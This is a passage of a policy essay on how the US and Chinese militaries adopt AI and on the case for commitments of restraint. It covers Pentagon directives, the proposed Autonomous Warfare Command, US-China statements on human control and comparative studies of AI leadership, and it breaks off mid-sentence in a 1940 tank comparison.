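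This uneven progress fits Horowitz's prediction, because a chatbot helps people with work they already do, while a drone swarm changes who does the fighting. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, a study by a former Army aviation officer, likewise predicts that physical autonomous systems will spread less easily than decision support. But swarms are also harder to build and need hardware, so organisational resistance is only one possible explanation.

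The strategy's own measures could hide the difference. Hegseth wants usage and "mission impact" to guide future funding. Usage is much easier to count, and by that measure a popular writing assistant will score higher than a drone programme that a few specialist units are testing. Access to a portal also has limited value in combat. The Cipher Brief points out that the military can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons, and an enemy would try to cut the connection. In March the Army announced a project to develop AI that works without a connection, but by June it was still in early development.

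### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June President Trump extended the push to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies with a memorandum called NSPM-11. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they should adjust commercial or open-source AI to their needs, from a range of suppliers, and build their own only where commercial products don't fit.
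- **Assurance:** they must test systems for reliability and control, and make sure that no company can switch off or alter a system that forces depend on.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, including the protection of civil liberties.

Trump set most of the deadlines at 90 or 120 days. By 3 September, the 90-day deadline, Hegseth had to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and officials had to produce a plan for access to computing. By 3 October, the 120-day deadline, agencies had to speed up the purchase of new models from several suppliers, start sharing data and models with one another, begin an AI training curriculum, and submit standard testing methods. Outsiders will find much of this hard to check, because part of the guidance is in a classified annex and the testing methods go to White House officials before any publication.

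In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" from the Biden memorandum that Trump replaced. If so, the new policy will differ from the old one in large part by how well agencies carry it out. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, stresses in the same article that the government depends on models it did not build and cannot replicate. On that account, adoption capacity includes the ability to keep good relations with suppliers as well as to train soldiers.

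### A command for drones

The most ambitious organisational change, an Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September, is still a plan. It would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, and each service would set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

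In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports the timetable set out in a memo of 30 November. The planning team was to tell the services by 4 December to create career fields for robotics and is to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December. The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have a first working version of the command by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation. If Congress does not pass it, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

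The career fields may matter more than the headquarters. Horowitz cites earlier research showing that militaries adopt innovations when they change their promotion rules so that experts in the new field can rise. A drone specialist who has to compete with pilots for promotion, before a board of pilots, has good reason to leave. But the services have yet to show that they will promote such specialists. The command would also start short of money, because Congress had offered only a small part of what the Pentagon wanted for its autonomous warfare group.

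### How China adopts

Chinese military writers describe modernisation in overlapping phases, from mechanisation to "informatisation" (the spread of digital networks) and now "intelligentisation". In intelligentised warfare, they expect the side that decides faster and better to win, with AI shortening the steps between finding a target and striking it.

China's government tries to speed adoption through military-civil fusion, a policy that directs universities, laboratories and companies towards military needs and makes it easier for civilian firms to win defence contracts. The Foreign Policy Research Institute calls the result a "whole-of-nation diffusion model". The PLA can take a commercial technique, buy a military version, and spread it through further contracts and experiments with doctrine. American officials first have to persuade companies and Congress. The institute found no single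 Chinese programme that matches the Pace-Setting Projects, but it sees state-directed projects and competitions as serving a similar purpose.

The institute's conclusion that China's military AI is "built for diffusion" may be right about the design. But the main evidence for the model is procurement, including the AI contracts that CSET studied, and contracts cannot show whether soldiers use the systems they receive or fight better with them. One reported use of DeepSeek's models, in military healthcare, is the kind of support work that Horowitz's theory would class as easy to adopt.

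Chinese writers are often less confident. For about a decade the PLA's press has criticised officers for "five incapables": some cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Decision-support tools might help such officers, but someone who cannot judge a situation will struggle to notice a bad recommendation. In 2024 CSET's Samuel Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that defence experts worried about gathering and managing military data and about testing AI systems properly.

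Foreign analysts add that China has not fought a large war since 1979, so the PLA has little combat data to train models on and few officers who have used new tools in battle. Hegseth's strategy describes two decades of American operational data as an advantage that no other military can copy. The data does give the United States an advantage in the kinds of war it has fought, but much of it comes from campaigns against insurgents and would be less useful in a naval war with China. Self-criticism in the PLA's press is also an imperfect measure of the PLA's weaknesses, because it often serves to justify reforms, and officers may since have fixed some of the problems.

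### Orders without money

Adam Lackey argued in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (July 2026) that the new American directives could stall because nobody had funded the software they require. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to US military commands, and acknowledges this commercial interest.

The argument depends on how the Pentagon pays for software. It has a dedicated software budget, but only as a limited pilot. Commands buy most of their AI tools from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training, repairs and flying hours. The Iran war drained those accounts, and the head of the Navy said the service was already cutting exercises and flight hours. On 24 June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $67.1 billion for defence. None of it was specifically for AI software. The closest item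 was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without details.

Anyone can check Lackey's description of the accounts, so the conflict of interest matters more for the proposed remedy, a dedicated funding line for AI software. Lackey concedes that emergency bills rarely contain such narrow lines, and commands might still find the money elsewhere. Maven added users despite the funding squeeze.

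But the number of user accounts can grow under contracts the Pentagon has already signed. Learning to use the software well requires exercises, which come out of the same budget as the software. A command short of money may therefore keep its licences and cut the training. The number of users would keep rising while useful adoption slowed.

The American directives can still achieve something without new money. Releasing data, accepting another office's security approval and changing promotion rules cost little, and these steps address Horowitz's organisational hurdle. Computing centres, software and practice still need funding, and Trump's memorandum makes its order for an AI test range "subject to the availability of appropriations".

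### Money without adoption

The Soviet navy, by contrast, tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and, in Horowitz's judgement, failed. After a navy buys or builds a carrier, its crew must still learn to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet, all at once. They learn this mainly by doing it for years. Horowitz noted in 2018 that China's navy had worked on carriers for two decades and was only beginning to be good at it.

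The comparison with AI has limits. Money and strategy also constrained the Soviet carrier programme, so poor organisation may not explain all of its failure. A carrier also makes far greater demands on a navy than an image-recognition program makes on an intelligence unit. Carriers are more comparable to autonomous swarms, which would need new commanders, tactics and supply systems. A state that spends heavily on swarms could still lose years learning to use them, and a rival with similar technology could catch up or move ahead in that time.

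## The case for commitments of restraint

Limits on military AI somewhat slow its adoption, which armed forces already struggle with. Supporters of restraint give two reasons for accepting the delay. The first is self-interest, because a state that tests and limits its own systems gets weapons that its commanders trust, that allies can work with and that companies are willing to supply. The second is shared danger, because a machine's mistake is less likely to start a war or make one worse if rivals hold back together. The first reason can hold even if China promises nothing, but the second depends on China, and often Russia, holding back too.

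### Gains for the state that holds back

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries, which identify threats largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A commander who remembers such a failure may keep the next automated system switched off, or have people watch it so closely that it saves little time. Testing can catch some of these faults beforehand.

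But a military that wants reliable weapons might test them without any written commitment. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the last rewrite of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, makes roughly this point in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He is not very worried about the next rewrite, because he trusts the military to put reliability first. On that view, a written rule matters most when a deadline or a budget puts pressure on the military to test less. The Pentagon's latest budget request, for example, would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

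The evidence about allies is weaker. Forces that fight together need to know how each other's systems behave, and common standards for testing and human control make that easier. Yet NATO's version of Maven became fully operational in June 2026, five months after Hegseth ordered officials to remove "blockers" in testing. Any concerns allies had about American standards did not stop them from using American software.

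Companies have made their support conditional. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February and March 2026 began when the company refused to drop two safeguards from its contract, one against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and one against domestic mass surveillance. By insisting on fewer limits, the Pentagon risked losing access to a model it was using in a war. However, other companies were willing to supply it, and the government has since tried to deter such refusals. Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, which suggests that the White House expects to need some of these companies anyway.

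### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main American commitment is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), separates autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets on their own, from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

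Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. At the development stage, the officials are the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that:

- the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask for new instructions;
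- its design takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets;
- there are plans to test it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to fool it;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

For the approval before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief, and the officials look for results instead of plans. Operators must have training and a clear way to switch functions off. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. If the algorithms, the targets or the place of use change substantially, the weapon needs both approvals again. AI developers update their models often, so how often a weapon returns for review depends heavily on what officials consider substantial.

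The directive's exemptions are wide. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior approval, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons and other objects, as long as an operator can step in. The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed drones or software that is not itself a weapon. A targeting platform that recommends a strike for a person to approve can therefore fall outside it, even if the person has only seconds to decide.

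The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate". A commander might meet the standard by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target before launch, then leaving the weapon to find individual targets. Press reports and officials often describe the policy as a rule that humans select every target, which is more than the directive requires. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon.

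The directive binds the department's staff, but the department can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary can waive the approvals it requires in cases of urgent military need. Congress has tightened this a little with a section of the fiscal 2026 defence law on notifying it of waivers, summarised in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws.

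Outsiders cannot check whether the Pentagon follows its own procedure. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congressional auditors have better access. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a report they published in October 2026, in which officials acknowledged that AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. The guidelines are broader than the directive, so the finding does not prove that any weapon skipped its review.

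The directive also partly enables the development of autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon revised it in 2023, Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide weapons developers through approval. Klare (2023), a critic of the revision, wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the new text seemed designed to bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal. This enabling role strengthens the argument from self-interest, because a developer who knows what reviewers want can build it in from the start.

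### The revision due in September

Trump's memorandum gave Hegseth until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version. The update may be late, or officials may have issued it without making it public. Either way, the 2023 text is the latest version available to people outside the government, so they can't tell what the revision changes.

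The order calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for consistency with the memorandum's four pillars. It does not repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does call for AI that is controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. A weapon could meet that definition even if its operator can only step in after it has selected a target.

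The revision could also extend the rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would bring systems like Maven much closer to senior review. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) favors a smaller update, but also argues that the rules have a gap because nobody agrees on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

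Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, worries that the Pentagon will loosen human control. He wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what the update would consider. Mike Rounds, a Republican, expects any policy on this technology to be outdated within six months.

A law would be harder for a defence secretary to change than a directive. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the directive's reviews into the annual defence bill. Weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets and allow people to take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee's Republican majority accepted the draft, which largely follows a Democratic bill. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its supporters evidently think that tighter rules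 and faster adoption are compatible.

### Dangers that rivals share

Suppose two rival navies send armed drone ships into the same strait. One ship's software misclassifies the other ship's sharp turn as an attack and fires, and the other ship's software fires back. Both sides could lose ships before an officer has looked at the data, and each government would then have to guess whether the other had intended to attack. Better testing by one navy would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the other navy's software might make the same error.

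The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signaled that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If the system had launched automatically on such a warning, nobody would have been there to make that judgment, so Americans and Soviets both had an interest in having a person in his position.

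Governments have tried to limit these dangers together in several ways:

| Instrument | What it asks for | Who joined | Does it bind? | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Legal reviews, testing, training, senior oversight of high-risk uses, a way to switch systems off | More than 50 states, including the United States but not China or Russia | No | No inspections |
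| REAIM summits (2023, 2024, 2026) | General principles for responsible use | Different states each time | No | No inspections |
| UN General Assembly resolutions (since 2023) | Further talks and reports on autonomous weapons | Large majorities, over Russian objections | No | Only votes and speeches are public |
| Talks in Geneva under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons | Possible rules for a treaty on autonomous weapons | The convention's members, including the United States, China and Russia | Only a finished treaty would, and only for states that join | States would have to agree on a method |
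| US-China statement (2024) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China | No | No agreed method |

The United States wrote the Political Declaration, and most of it matches what the Pentagon already required of itself, so signing it changed little for Washington. The declaration may help other militaries set up reviews they did not have, but it does not constrain the rivals the United States worries about most. An early draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the version states endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

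Support from the major powers has weakened at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the closing statement in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the statement but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

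The United States has also moved from supporting to opposing United Nations resolutions on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons in December 2023 with 152 votes, including that of the United States. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. In November 2025 a similar text won 156 votes in the assembly's disarmament committee, but the United States joined Russia in opposing it. These resolutions show that most states want limits, but they cannot impose limits on the few states that build the most advanced systems.

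A treaty could do so, but the Geneva talks work by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The experts' group was due to finish its work in time for a review conference in November 2026. Definitions are another obstacle. In 2018 China said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But it defined such weapons as machines that nobody can stop once they start and that learn in ways people do not expect. Hardly any real weapon would meet that definition, and few militaries would want a weapon that did.

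The most specific promise between the two main rivals, the United States and China, came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but neither defined human control or said whether AI could advise the person deciding.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

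After Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, China's state news agency published a list of results, which the Chinese military's English-language website carried as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The list ranges from trade to Iran's nuclear programme. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel lets officials explain an accident but doesn't limit what either side may build, and "AI-related incidents" could mean cyberattacks or failures of civilian systems as easily as a misfiring weapon.

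The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. This time the most important claim about military AI came from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). China's account did include a more general line that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

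Bessent gave two different descriptions of the agreement. In the broader one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the narrower one, neither side should start a "major military operation" unless a person takes part in the decision, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The broader version might rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while the narrower one would allow thousands of them if a person ordered the operation. The narrower version would require almost no change from either military, since neither is known to want machines that start wars by themselves.

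*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement's legal status is weaker than even that of the 2024 nuclear statement, which both sides wrote down. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could put the agreement in writing there.

The talks have not slowed U.S. policy in other areas. The United States tightened controls on Chinese access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement and that American labs had to keep their lead.

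### Checking promises about software

Sceptics object that a rival could break any of these promises without much risk of detection. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles, each could count the other's launchers from satellites and, under some treaties, send inspectors to watch the other side destroy them. But a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not, because the difference may be a setting in its software.

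A military has good reason to keep inspectors from examining a weapon's code, because they would learn how the weapon finds its targets and so how to fool it. Even an honest inspection would only establish what the weapon did that day, since its owner could install different software an hour later. Tests have the same weakness, because a state can demonstrate a version that requires human approval and keep one that doesn't for war.

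Human involvement is also hard to judge from outside, because a rushed approval satisfies a rule requiring it just as a careful one does. The records that the Senate committee wants weapons to keep could help American investigators tell rushed approvals from careful ones. But neither the United States nor China is likely to share such records with the other, since they would reveal tactics and targets.

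The temptation to cheat would probably be greatest in wartime. If an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, the operator's side must either lose the drone or let it act alone. Planners who expect that choice have a reason to build in an autonomous mode beforehand, even if they hope not to use it.

A simple model helps to separate this objection from the two arguments for restraint. Let *c* be the military cost of a limit in lost speed or capability. Let *s* be what the state gains from the limit whatever its rival does, mostly through fewer failures. Let *m* be the extra gain if the rival holds back too, and *p* the probability that it does. The limit is worth adopting if

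*s* + *p* × *m* > *c*.

The possibility of cheating lowers *p*. This defeats the case for a limit whose main benefit depends on the rival, such as a promise not to build drone swarms. It weakens the case for a testing rule much less, because most of that rule's benefit is in *s*. The model overstates the case for restraint in one respect, because it treats *c* as fixed, when *c* may be far higher if the rival has secretly not held back.

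### Promises that need less checking

One reply to the sceptics is to ban only what no sensible government wants to do. A state whose forces could survive a first strike gains little by leaving a nuclear launch to a machine, so it gives up little by promising not to, and a rival gains little by breaking the same promise. The Senate committee's draft would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, a ban that Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator, proposed in a separate bill.

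That omission points to the weakness of narrow bans. A person who must decide within minutes depends on information from warning systems and options from planning software. A promise that covers only the final decision still allows AI to shape that information and those options. Petrov could doubt his computer partly because it reported only a few missiles, and he expected a real attack to involve many more. A future officer might face a false warning that is more detailed and convincing.

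Incident channels need even less trust, because they work without either side disclosing its software. A government whose drone fires by accident wants the other side to believe it was an accident, and a call within minutes is more credible than a statement the next day. But the rival has to answer, and China declined the Pentagon's request for a call with its defence minister after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The agreement of September 2026 will matter most if officials keep using the channel when relations are bad.

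States can also agree on behaviour that others can see. In 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their ships, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea. It set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together, without limiting the size of either navy, and the two navies met regularly to go over complaints. A similar agreement for drone ships could require them to keep a minimum distance from crewed vessels, or require states to announce where they are testing armed drones. States could check the distance with radar and cameras, without inspecting the software. Measures like these reduce the chance of an accident near a rival's forces, but they offer little protection once two countries are fighting.

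Some restraint would benefit the United States even if China did not reciprocate. If testing catches a fault that would have grounded a drone fleet in its first week of combat, the United States benefits whether or not the PLA tests its own drones. But each further round of tests is likely to find fewer faults while adding to the delay, so self-interest supports a good deal of testing but not every limit that campaigners want. It also gives a state no reason to give up an effective weapon that its rival is building too, unless the restraint is mutual and can be verified.

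### Effects on what states buy

There is no publicly known case in which one of these commitments led the United States or China to cancel or decline to buy an AI weapon. The directive was the most likely to do so, because it has been in force longest and gives named officials the power to refuse. But the Pentagon does not release individual reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether those officials have ever rejected a weapon. The directive's 2023 rewrite added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense.

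The lack of a known refusal has at least two possible explanations. The exemptions may be wide enough to cover most of what the services want. Or the services may keep a human operator in their designs to avoid the approval process, in which case the directive does change what they build. A weapon that nobody proposes leaves no record, so the public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

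Recent Pentagon decisions give little sign of restraint. The Pentagon sought a huge increase for its autonomous warfare group in the same year it was due to rewrite the directive. Eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, its planners issued the memo, reported by Vincent, that set deadlines for the new Autonomous Warfare Command. None of this breaks the agreement Bessent described, at least in its narrower version. That is part of the problem, because an agreement that allows every existing plan will not change any of them.

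Anthropic's refusal had a more visible effect than any promise between governments, since it led Trump to order agencies to stop using the company's model. But the Pentagon responded by looking for other suppliers and did not give up the uses Anthropic objected to.

There is even less information about China. Neither the 2024 nuclear statement nor the Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks names a system that the PLA would have to give up or change. In the United States, Congress may at least learn from waiver notices when the Pentagon waives its own rule, and the Senate's proposed incident repository would record what went wrong afterwards.

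## What comparisons between countries show

The countries that spend most on military AI do not always adopt it best or regulate it most tightly, so comparing them should give some idea of what an advantage depends on. *Pathways to Technological Hegemony*, by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra in the Brazilian journal *Revista de Estudos Internacionais*, addresses this question most directly. It compares the United States and China and concludes that government investment and military integration are "the most decisive factors" for leadership in AI, according to the *Deep Dive* summary in Inkstick, a foreign policy magazine.

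Military integration here means building AI into the armed forces, through programmes such as Project Maven or China's military-civil fusion. Oliveira and colleagues concluded that a country could lead in this without a thriving private technology sector or its own supply of advanced chips, and under either country's approach to regulation, but they compared only two countries, which is too few to show this. If the conclusion is right, it would contradict the common belief in Washington that Silicon Valley's culture explains the American lead. It would also seem to support the view that spending determines which country leads, at least where the state does the spending.

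### The method and the truth table

Oliveira and colleagues used Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA), which is meant for comparisons with too few cases for ordinary statistics. The researcher chooses an outcome and several conditions that might explain it. In the simplest version, each case then gets a 1 for every condition it meets and a 0 for every condition it doesn't. A truth table lists the combinations that result, and the researcher uses it to test two relationships:

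- A condition is **necessary** if every case with the outcome has it. Its consistency is the number of cases with both the condition and the outcome, divided by the number with the outcome.
- A condition is **sufficient** if every case that has it also has the outcome. Its consistency is the number of cases with both, divided by the number with the condition.

A consistency of 1.0 means there are no exceptions. Researchers also report coverage. For a necessary condition, coverage falls when many unsuccessful cases also have the condition. Researchers then simplify the table by removing conditions that make no difference to the outcome.

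For the United States and China, the table looks roughly like this:

| | Tight regulation | Government investment | Private-sector dynamism | Military integration | Chip dependence | AI leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0* | 1 | 1* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 1* | 1 | 0* | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The codes with an asterisk are inferences. Private-sector dynamism can fail the test of necessity only if one of the two leaders lacks it, and the United States almost certainly has it. The two countries differ in their approaches to regulation. Defining the condition as light regulation would swap their codes but wouldn't change the argument.

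### Why two successes prove little

Government investment and military integration pass the test of necessity because both countries have them, and any other trait the two countries share would pass too. For example, both have nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and more than 300 million people, and each of these would score 1.0 as a necessary condition for AI leadership.

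A study can't test whether a condition is sufficient for leadership unless it includes a country that failed. In this table, even dependence on foreign chips looks sufficient, because the only country that has it is a leader. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, only two of which appear in the study. Eight combinations include both government investment and military integration, and nobody has observed six of those eight. Anyone who concludes that these two conditions are enough, whatever the others are, is assuming the result for those six.

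If China leads with tight rules and the United States leads with loose ones, neither approach is necessary for leadership, but regulation could still have a large effect. Suppose Chinese rules on what chatbots may say had set the country's labs back by six months. China would still be one of the two leaders and get a 1, so the delay would not appear in the table.

The chip codes have a different problem, because they measure dependence on foreign producers rather than access to chips. The United States counts as dependent because TSMC and South Korea's Samsung make its advanced chips, while China counts as less dependent because it has invested in its own producers, such as SMIC. But American companies can buy the best chips made in Taiwan, while Chinese companies face export controls. A code for access would put the United States ahead. The study shows that a country can lead without making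 its own chips, but not that chips don't matter.

A single code for investment also gives the United States and China the same score, 1, even though they spend differently. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes American capital as a bet on frontier AI and Chinese capital as a set of narrower investments across manufacturing and consumer products. These strategies could have quite different military results.

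The study's outcome, leadership in AI, is also a problem because the study measures it partly by chatbot rankings. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, the best American models outperformed the best Chinese ones by about 9% in early 2024 and by less than 2% a year later. Oliveira and colleagues attribute the narrowing gap partly to the Chinese state's ability to coordinate efforts to get around export controls. That may be right, but a chatbot ranking does not measure whether either military can find a camouflaged launcher. Simply replacing the ranking with military advantage would not help, because military integration would then be both a proposed cause and a large part of the outcome.

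The order of events also makes it doubtful that military programmes produced the lead in chatbots. In June 2017, Google published the paper that introduced transformers, the design behind today's language models, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Project Maven had begun two months earlier.

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their study is narrow and suggest adding the European Union, Japan and India. Inkstick nevertheless concludes from the study that governments hoping to reach the frontier will need to spend heavily and integrate AI into defence, but two cases are not enough to support that advice.

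### Studies with more countries

*Running for artificial intelligence policy in G20 Countries* (Filgueiras, 2022) used qualitative comparative analysis to study 20 large economies, including several that had done badly. The outcome it measured was the number of AI patents from 2015 to 2020, which ranged from 34,588 for the United States to none for Argentina. It compared 18 policy instruments, including research grants, government purchasing, ethical oversight and regulation of new technologies.

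Three instruments passed the usual threshold for necessity, a consistency of 0.8: project grants, networks that connect developers with industry, and public consultation. Each had a consistency of 0.88. But consultation had a coverage of only 0.54, because many countries that consulted the public produced few patents. Brazil, for example, drew up its AI strategy after extensive consultation but had only nine patents. If the sample had included only successful countries, consultation would have looked much more important.

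Even a comparison of 20 countries can produce misleading patterns. Of the five financing instruments that Filgueiras studied, the United States and Brazil differed only in government purchasing of AI, and their patent counts differed by more than 34,000. This doesn't show that purchasing explains the gap, because patent counts also depend on the size of a country's economy, its universities and its technology companies, none of which is among the 18 instruments.

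Whether China counts as a success can depend on the choice of patent data. On Filgueiras's scale from 0 to 1, the United States scored 0.95 and China 0.23, behind Japan, South Korea and France. In the underlying OECD data, China had 630 AI patents in 2019. *Impact of USA-China Technological Rivalry on Global Innovation and Economic Competitiveness* (Xu and Liu, 2025) reports 68,400 Chinese AI patent applications for the same year, more than three times the American number. Applications are not the same as published patents, and the databases identify AI differently, but the gap is too large to ignore in a method that starts by sorting countries into successes and failures.

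Xu and Liu also compared only the United States and China, using 99 official documents and statistics on five technologies. They concluded that China leads in quantity and the United States in quality. But in their own figures, China scored higher than the United States on the Nature Index, which counts contributions to selected high-quality scientific journals (32,122 against 22,083 in 2024). Like Oliveira and colleagues, they accept that studying only two countries limits how far their findings apply.

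The study closest to military AI is *Evaluating the integration of artificial intelligence technologies in defense activities*, by Kouakou and Szego (2024). They searched for patents that combine AI with defence technology in 33 countries with defence industries, from 1990 to 2020. For each of 36 AI technologies, they counted how often it appeared in the same patent as other technologies. For example, a patent that combined image recognition with missile guidance would add to the count for image recognition. They then merged the counts into one index from 0 to 1.

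The United States ranked first by a wide margin, followed by Germany and the United Kingdom. China was in the top ten, although its first such patents dated from 2013. Russia was thirtieth. Saudi Arabia, one of the world's largest military spenders, was in the bottom three, which suggests that a large defence budget is not enough for a high rank. But Saudi Arabia has bought most of its weapons abroad, and this index does not measure how well a military uses imported systems.

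Kouakou and Szego also tested what raises a country's score. Military spending had a positive effect, and so did the performance of the country's innovation system, meaning how well it creates and combines knowledge across many fields. This gives some support to both the spending view and the adoption view. The innovation result is less secure than it looks, because innovation performance and the country's score are both measured with patents, so a country that patents widely will tend to do well on both. Patents also leave out secret inventions and don't show whether soldiers ever used the technology.

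Following countries before and after they change a policy would give better evidence of its effect. *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, July 2026) does this as part of a study of AI readiness in 193 countries. Readiness covers the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions a state needs to use AI. Countries adopted their first national AI strategies in different years, so the researchers could compare those that had just adopted one with those that had not. The effects around adoption were small and statistically uncertain.

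Strategies may still be useful despite this result, because the data covered only 2019 to 2023 and measured civilian outcomes, such as online public services. A strategy might take longer to work, and an order to a military can be more forceful than a national plan. But the result is a reason not to treat the publication of a strategy as evidence of adoption. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues similarly distinguish the inputs a state controls from the power those inputs might give it.

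Historical comparisons cover much longer periods. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* applies Jeffrey Ding's argument about invention and diffusion to Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). Japan is an especially useful case because it did not overtake the United States despite its strength in electronics and semiconductors in the 1980s, so the book covers a disappointment as well as successes. But the book is mainly about economic leadership, and states can win or lose wars long before economic differences have their full effect.

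### French and German armour in 1940

Germany attacked in the west in May 1940 with about 2,500 tanks, while France alone had roughly 3,000 on its north-eastern front. More than half of the German tanks were light models, some armed only with machine guns, and the best French tanks had thicker armour and more powerful guns. Yet German armoured units crossed the Meuse at Sedan within four days and reached the Channel a week later. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

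Germany concentrated its tanks in ten armoured divisions, with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers that could keep up with them. Commanders near the front had considerable freedom to exploit an opening. France spread many of its tanks among infantry units, and its heavy armoured divisions were only months old. French doctrine relied on carefully prepared battles under central control, so orders often arrived after the situation had changed.

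The comparison comes close to holding the number and basic quality of tanks constant. It shows that neither can explain the result, which fits adoption-capacity theory well. It does not isolate organisation, however, because much else differed:

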